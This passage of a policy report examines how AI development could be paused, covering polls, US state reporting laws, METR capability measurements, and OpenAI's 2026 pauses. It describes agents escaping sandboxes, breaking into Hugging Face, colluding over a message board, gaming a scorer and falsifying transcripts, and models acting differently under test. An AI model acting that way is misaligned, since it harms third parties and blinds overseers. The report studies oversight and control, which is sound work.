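| Pew Research Center | February 17 to 23, 2026 | How fast AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
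| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | October 2026 | How fast AI is developing | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

The Pew and AP-NORC polls suggest that the opinion that AI is moving too fast is firmer than the other opinions about its speed. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC results picked a speed. The share who answered "too fast" was still nearly the same in both polls. The shares who answered "about right" and "too slow" were higher in the AP-NORC poll, perhaps because some people without a view chose those answers when they had to pick one. The polls were eight months apart, though, so changes of opinion could also explain the difference.

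The questions about a pause probably make support look firmer than it is. Verasight told people that "some experts have proposed a temporary pause", which makes the idea sound respectable, and said it would last "until stronger regulations are in place". The question did not mention what people might lose. The Future of Life Institute's condition, proof of safety, is far more demanding and could prolong a pause for decades. Yet it attracted almost as much support, which suggests that many people were endorsing caution in general rather than a particular condition for restarting.

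People choose a milder option when a survey offers one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, found that most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to an outright ban or no restrictions. These answers are compatible with support for a pause, since someone can want AI to slow down, accept a temporary stop and still oppose a permanent one. But citing the Verasight figure as support for a ban would be misusing it.

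People can still support restrictions when told of a drawback. Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February 2026 for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* and found that they consistently preferred rules on AI even if the United States might lose its lead. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

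Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening them. People worried about such misuse might prefer tighter control over who can use a model, rather than a halt to its development.

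### Giving people time to think

A survey usually records what someone thinks after a few seconds of thought. A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, and gives them time to hear from experts and argue with one another before making recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar, but the organizers ask the same questions before and after the discussions to measure how opinions change.

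Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024, while it was chairing meetings of the European Union's governments. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends to advise on Europe's AI policy in general. A panel on halting advanced AI would need to discuss narrower questions, such as how long a pause should last, who could end it, and which medical or economic benefits people would be willing to delay. Such questions can take a lot of time. The Cambridge citizens' board spent about 100 hours on a single kind of laboratory.

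The people who choose a panel's experts and write its briefing material can bias it. A panel also has less authority than a referendum, because only the participants have heard the evidence and nobody elected them. But its members can propose conditions and compromises, whereas Austria's voters could only answer Yes or No.

### Can voters judge a technical risk?

Critics of public votes argue that most people cannot judge technical dangers. Few voters can estimate how likely a reactor is to have a serious accident, or tell whether a test of an AI model's ability to help make a biological weapon was any good. They may worry most about harms that are easy to notice, such as noise from a data center, and overlook a dangerous ability in an AI model running inside it.

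The usual reply is that deciding how much risk to accept is not a technical question. Engineers could estimate the chance of an accident at Zwentendorf, but their training gave them no special ability to judge whether a tenth of Austria's electricity was worth that risk. The people who would live with the consequences had at least as good a claim to decide. Experts can also have interests of their own, such as a career in the industry or a grant that depends on the work continuing.

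This reply is right about who should decide, but voters still need a decent estimate of the risk. If experts tell them that a disaster is a thousand times less likely than it is, they may accept a danger they would otherwise refuse. Experts disagree enormously about the odds of a disaster from advanced AI, and much of the best evidence is inside the companies. A referendum would be a poor way to settle that disagreement, and it could favor the side with the larger advertising budget.

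Votes are also slow. Austria held its referendum five months after calling it, and the plant sat idle in the meantime. An AI company could finish training a model and release it in that time. If the evidence pointed to a catastrophe within weeks, officials would have to act without a vote.

Voters could instead help set the rules beforehand. They, or a citizens' assembly advising them, could say how much risk would justify a halt and who should have the power to order one. Experts would then judge whether the evidence in a particular case met that standard. Even then, an AI catastrophe could harm people in countries that had no say in the decision.

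## California's reporting law and the case for monitoring before harm

Even if voters set the standard for a halt, someone has to find out how large the risk is. In September 2025, California became the first American state to make AI companies disclose some of what they know, through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53.

### Why look for danger before anyone is hurt

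The main argument for early monitoring is that officials need evidence to justify a halt, and gathering it can take months. A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to decide on a halt and carry it out. The FAA grounded the MD-11 four days after the Louisville crash, but it already had wreckage to examine and the power to act.

Regulators can learn from air crashes because each one kills a limited number of people and the lesson protects everyone who flies afterward. Waiting for a disaster to show that an AI model can help someone design a contagious disease would be much more dangerous, because the disease might kill far more people. Some steps also can't be undone, even if no one has been hurt yet. A company can't recall model weights it has published, and a sufficiently capable system might prevent people from halting it.

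Telling the public early also lets outside scientists check a company's claims and legislators debate the rules while there is no emergency. The citizens' board in Cambridge could spend months studying recombinant DNA because the dispute began before Harvard had built its laboratory.

The case for acting early must address the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026): AI systems are improving rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and an unnecessary halt would delay useful products. But if governments wait for conclusive data, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

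Monitoring does much less harm than either mistake and is easy to reverse, but the dilemma remains because the results are often inconclusive. In 2025 several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. A regulator would have blocked the releases if it required proof of safety, but would have had no grounds to intervene if it required proof of danger. Governments therefore need to decide in advance how to respond to inconclusive results.

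### What SB 53 requires

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53, which followed a year later and emphasized disclosure. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

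*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliated companies had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. In the law's findings, lawmakers acknowledged that smaller companies' models might also pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

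The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
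- evade the control of its developer or user.

Companies have to disclose different things to different people:

| Disclosure | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Review at least once a year; publish major changes within 30 days | The public |
| Report on a new model | By the time of release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | California's Office of Emergency Services |
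| Incident report | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours after discovery | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

A safety framework is a large developer's plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company must also follow its published plan. When it releases a model, it must summarize its assessment of the catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

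Without the summaries of internal use, the state might learn nothing about a model that a company's staff had been using for months before its release. But a summary contains only what the company's own assessment found, and the law does not give the state the right to send in its own testers.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only type of incident that can be reportable before any harm occurs is one where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that escaped onto the internet without deceiving or hurting anyone might not qualify, and OpenAI's 2026 agent incident made such an escape less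 hypothetical.

Employees can fill some of the gaps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law protects whistleblowers who warn regulators or their employers about violations or dangers from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports a concern monthly updates. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovered a danger while doing other work might not be covered, and the law does not protect someone who goes straight to a newspaper.

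A large developer that breaks these rules can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

SB 53 gives nobody the power to halt an AI system. The Office of Emergency Services could receive a report that a model had escaped its developer's control, but it could not use SB 53 to order the developer to end a training run or withdraw the model. (Perez counted a different California law, the AI Transparency Act, among those with a binding stop requirement.) A company can promise in its framework to stop under certain conditions, and breaking that promise would violate SB 53. But the company chooses the conditions and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

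### New York's version, and the threat of a federal override

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was stronger when lawmakers first passed it in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and on March 27, 2026, she signed the amended version, which dropped the prohibition. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as closely tracking SB 53 in many respects.

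The amendment also reduced the law's reach and its penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the law now defines large developers by revenue rather than compute, which narrows the group of developers with the most duties. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million.

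New York did keep a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. Pozza, Scott and White write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so New York could ask for more information without passing another law. But the act has no whistleblower protections like California's, and it does not take effect until January 1, 2027.

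Congress could override, or "preempt", both laws. Late in 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws, threatening lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In June 2026 two members of the House, one from each party, proposed preempting state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published in September, describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws.

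Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections, though a federal standard might follow. Replacing the state laws could be worthwhile if the federal government gained the power to stop a dangerous model. A federal law that overrode them without imposing serious reporting requirements would remove one of the few legal sources of early warning.

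### Who else could raise the alarm

Britain and the United States both have government bodies that test advanced models. Britain set up its institute in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the federal standards agency. Government testers can work with classified information about weapons that a company or university may not be allowed to see. But both bodies at first relied on voluntary agreements with developers, so a company could decide how much access to give them.

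Independent evaluators have the same problem. METR, an American nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. METR (2026) concluded that the model was substantially better than an earlier one at tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR published its September 23 observations on November 9.

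Companies also produce their own risk reports. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly without a legal duty to do so. Outsiders can use these documents to hold companies to their commitments. In November 2026, METR published a much deeper study of Anthropic. It found that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who compared these findings with Anthropic's safety policy and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders could not have made that comparison if Anthropic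 had kept its policy private.

### How far AI can advance while a law is being written

METR's best-known measurement shows how quickly evidence about AI can go out of date. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

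chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, H is the time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is one half.

Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a model with a 27-hour horizon does not need 27 hours to do a task that takes people that long. It also won't succeed half the time at every such task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

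Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had reached 27 hours, meaning they could complete tasks that take a person that long. At that rate of doubling, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If a legislature took a year to pass a law and the trend held, the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

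A year is a normal pace for a legislature. The RAISE Act takes effect 18 months after New York lawmakers first passed it. If time horizons kept doubling at the same rate, they would grow more than thirtyfold in that time.

The trend may not last. Early in 2026, the post *METR time horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November. Even at threefold growth, a 27-hour horizon would reach about two working weeks within a year.

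The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. For a 3.6-month doubling time, that range would mean growth of between eight and thirteen times a year. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error that large would shift the estimated date when a model reaches a given level by about four months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time.

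Individual estimates can be very noisy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although it had changed the tasks by then.

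Some tenfold increases in time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth was less impressive than it looked, but this does not account for growth at today's much longer horizons.

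Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about a year and a half behind the extrapolated ones. Naam finds the gaps are growing.

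METR's own results on open-ended tasks are similar. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, although the best models had improved over a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

These results are a good reason not to treat a tenfold longer time horizon as ten times the danger, and not to halt development based on time horizon alone. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can quickly check whether a program has broken into a computer, and AI has improved fastest on tasks where success is easy to check. A government might have years before AI can run a research laboratory but only months before it becomes much better at hacking.

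Evaluators also struggle to keep up. A post titled *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. The same work on 270-hour tasks would take 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. Evaluators could hire more people, but each person would still need almost seven weeks per task, and by then the length of tasks that models can complete would be nearly halfway to doubling again.

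### Can anyone trust the warnings?

Tests can miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model may behave better in a test than it will after release. Evaluators can sometimes catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before acting, but that won't help if the model doesn't need to write its reasoning down.

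Tests can miss a model's abilities, so reassuring results deserve more distrust than alarming ones. A model that builds a working cyberweapon in a fair test has shown that it can, but if it fails, the evaluators may have given it poor tools or too little time, or the model may have held back. Monitoring is therefore better at justifying a halt than at showing that a halt is unnecessary, and a company should not be able to treat one clean test as permission to continue.

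Companies also choose what outsiders see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. But METR had negotiated the right to tell readers that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the company.

SB 53 offers some protection against selective disclosure. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that redacts a published document must explain why and keep the full version for five years. But a company can still avoid an unfavorable result by not running the test. Giving government testers a legal right to examine a model would address this much better than stricter publication rules.

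Publication can also cause harm. A detailed account of how a model helped make a pathogen could help someone else make one, and a description of a security flaw could help attackers exploit it before anyone fixes it. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable safety concern, though withholding such information could also help Anthropic against its competitors.

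The best answer is to give officials the details in confidence and give the public a summary. SB 53 already does this for incidents by exempting the reports from California's public records law and requiring the Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized summary every year, starting in 2027. But anonymity could hide which company has repeated problems, and an annual summary could describe an incident from nearly a year earlier, when the best models had perhaps a tenth of the time horizon they had by the time the summary came out. After a serious incident, the state could instead announce within days what kind of system was involved, how bad the danger was and whether it had passed, and keep the technical details secret until they were safe to release.

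## OpenAI's escaped agents and its training pauses in 2026

A developer can halt its own AI system without waiting for a law, a court or a vote. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so repeatedly in the second half of 2026, after AI agents that it was testing broke into another company's computers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws in software. It had turned off some safeguards so that the tests would measure everything the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. The agents escaped, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. They copied private code and data.

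The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and some of its tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many agents soon worked out the answers by cheating. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had done it, though OpenAI's version of the scorer did not, and they went into Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the scorer.

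### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, as Perez recounts. OpenAI had received clues much earlier. Its technical report of August 26 (OpenAI, 2026) gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave one another messages and reach the internet despite restrictions. An internal team notices some of this. |
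| June 27 | A security tool flags unusual network activity. Staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI shuts the service down and rebuilds it. |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume. |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
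| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has hacked it. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the hack affected OpenAI's data. |
| July 19 | A security tool flags agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the hack and tells Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in, and four from Hugging Face's announcement, to trace the attack to its own agents. This was partly luck, because the alert on July 19 concerned activity that had played no part in the break-in. But Hugging Face's investigators had already found an OpenAI address, so the agents' role would probably have become known anyway.

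OpenAI's most instructive mistake was resuming the tests on July 7, before the people in charge understood what had gone wrong. The responders had closed the route they knew about, but the leaders in charge did not know that the agents had been using the service to exchange messages. Another team had seen them do it in May. Within about a day of the restart, the agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again.

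OpenAI may have been warned even earlier. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack, after tests showed that models could escape their environments, OpenAI was warned that its way of training them might lead to agents getting loose and hacking others. If the report is right, OpenAI's main failure was that it didn't act on what some of its people already knew. OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded more quickly to some early signals.

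### How the story changed

At first, the public heard about only one AI system, which had caused a breach at Hugging Face while trying to pass a test. The news outlet Axios covered OpenAI's announcement in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Two reports published on August 26 described activity on a much larger scale. OpenAI's report named two models. An internal research model that the company had never intended to release did most of the damage, and the other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which the company was already selling. The second report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), was by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control. It found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message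 board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. A few refused to take part, including one that called the hacking "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

Stopping one agent would not have ended the attack, because the others could have continued with the passwords and methods it had shared. Even ending a whole test can leave behind material that other agents can use. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found such material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to one of the company's internal services.

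The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had seen affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two statements conflict unless they concern different records. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people, but people deciding whether to halt a system would rely on similar records.

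### The August pause

OpenAI began the shutdown on July 20 by blocking the hacking test from running and sharply restricting the research systems' internet connections. By July 23 it believed it had stopped all work using the research model and its close relatives, but on July 29 it found one more version still running. Stopping every version took nine days, even though the model existed only on OpenAI's own systems.

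OpenAI found another reason for caution in August, while developing a more capable model called Astra. On August 7, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top hacking rating in its own rulebook for dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework. A model gets this rating if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading company publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

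On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a broader pause, and it announced another in the fall:

| | August pause | September pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability | An agent in training contacted an outside chatbot |
| Length | Two weeks | 11 days, September 20 to October 1 |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models |
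| What OpenAI fixed | Isolation of research systems; gaps in monitoring | The network flaw, with blocks in two independent layers |

The public learned about the two-week pause only afterward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives no start or end date and does not name anyone who made the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions, with no formal say for anyone outside OpenAI and its board.

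OpenAI restarted research one workload at a time, as each met the new requirements. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold pending more evidence that its models were aligned, meaning that they behave as people intend. It did not specify how much evidence would be enough, and the run was still on hold on August 26.

OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much compute as the work it checked. It also estimated that the monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running in July. That second estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had used the incident to make the monitoring better at spotting this type of behavior. An alert also doesn't guarantee a halt, as the decision on June 27 showed.

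### The September pause

The new system faced a real incident on September 20, when an agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate.

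OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work after the September alert. In August, it had told staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was false. Fortune (2026) described this as an automatic pause, but OpenAI's wording left it to staff. If OpenAI rated the September alert as that severe, its staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

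The escape also showed that the August repairs were incomplete. OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after investigating the cause and adding the new blocks. It was still working out what should justify a restart. On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and offered only initial guidelines.

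### A withheld model and a 35-second stop

In late September OpenAI also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in safety tests, both in staying within what users had authorized and in accurately reporting what it had done. Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But Baronchelli noted that OpenAI had not released enough information for outsiders to judge how likely the model was to cause harm.

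OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, also covers models that only the company's staff can use. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release, and requires the model to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors everything they do, and automatically stops the work if a model reaches the internet.

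A central system called Control Room can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. This is an improvement on the situation in July, when OpenAI had trouble finding every running version of one model.

But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. In September it took about two and a half hours to stop the work, so a faster shutdown would save almost no time. The automatic stop helps more, because nobody has to decide, but it works only for dangers that OpenAI has anticipated and can detect. Neither stop can remove a program that an agent has left on another company's computers.

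The research rules also stop applying when staff start using a model for ordinary work, which is when it gains access to the internet, OpenAI's source code and the company's internal chats. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more at this stage on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

The sandboxes are still imperfect. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new defenses. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. It is much better to discover such gaps in a deliberate test than after someone has been harmed, but the results are a good reason not to rely on a sandbox alone.

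### Anthropic takes its tests offline

Anthropic initially said it did not need a pause like OpenAI's in August because its own safeguards prevented the misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its work after incidents of its own. In one, a contractor's test environment had accidentally allowed internet access. By the time of that report, Anthropic had resumed most of the work under new safeguards.

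On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was narrower than OpenAI's September pause, which stopped the training and evaluation themselves. Anthropic could keep developing models, so it could maintain the suspension for much longer.

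Taking tests offline has two weaknesses. The suspension covered evaluations, but some of Claude's unintended actions had happened while staff were using it for other work. A model that behaves well offline might also behave differently on the real internet, where customers will use it.

### Can a company be trusted to stop itself?

Companies can act quickly, and they know more about their models than anyone else does. OpenAI's staff could read the agents' reasoning and knew which tests were running. In mid-July a regulator would have known only that somebody had hacked Hugging Face, and not whom to order to stop.

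A company can also act on weaker evidence than a government might need. OpenAI restricted work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out a dangerous ability. It did not conclude that Astra had reached the Critical level until September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. An agency that had to defend its order in court might have waited for that conclusion and acted more than three weeks later.

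Yet the people with the best information had judged in June that the test did not need to stop. The agents were also fairly easy to notice, because they crashed an internal service and wrote openly about hacking in their reasoning. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A more capable system might be harder to notice, which would make a company's inside knowledge less useful.

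Short pauses are a reasonable response to a gap in a network, which engineers can find and close, but a less convincing one to a problem with how a model behaves. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during one of the research model's training runs. In November it wrote that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The pauses gave OpenAI time to build better barriers, but its models might still try to get past them.

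Competition makes longer pauses difficult. The biologists who deferred their experiments in 1974 persuaded nearly everyone in their field to do the same, so no laboratory fell far behind. OpenAI's rivals, however, could keep training while it paused. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed that companies adopt common rules. Despite commercial pressure, OpenAI accepted delays, including an open-ended one for its largest run. But nobody outside the company can tell how much longer it would have paused if its competitors had stopped too.

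Outsiders could check very little. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI without pay. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they wrote that they had disclosed any removal important to their conclusions. More seriously, their assignment excluded OpenAI's response and planned repairs, so they could describe what the agents had done but not judge whether it was safe to resume.

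No agency made OpenAI's pauses mandatory or controlled how its work resumed, whereas the FAA had done both with the MD-11s. Congress had passed no law designed to stop AI, though members had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. After OpenAI withheld its model, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance program at Oxford, argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

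METR has proposed a partial remedy. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyze their training data. During a pause, investigators with that access could test a company's repairs before training resumed. In July, before OpenAI restarted its tests, they might have asked what else the agents had been doing.

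## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

OpenAI chose when to pause and resume its models, but on June 12, 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote to restrict which foreign parties can obtain sensitive goods and technology.

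### A model that was too good at hacking

Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026. It could find unknown security flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg Government's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for decades.

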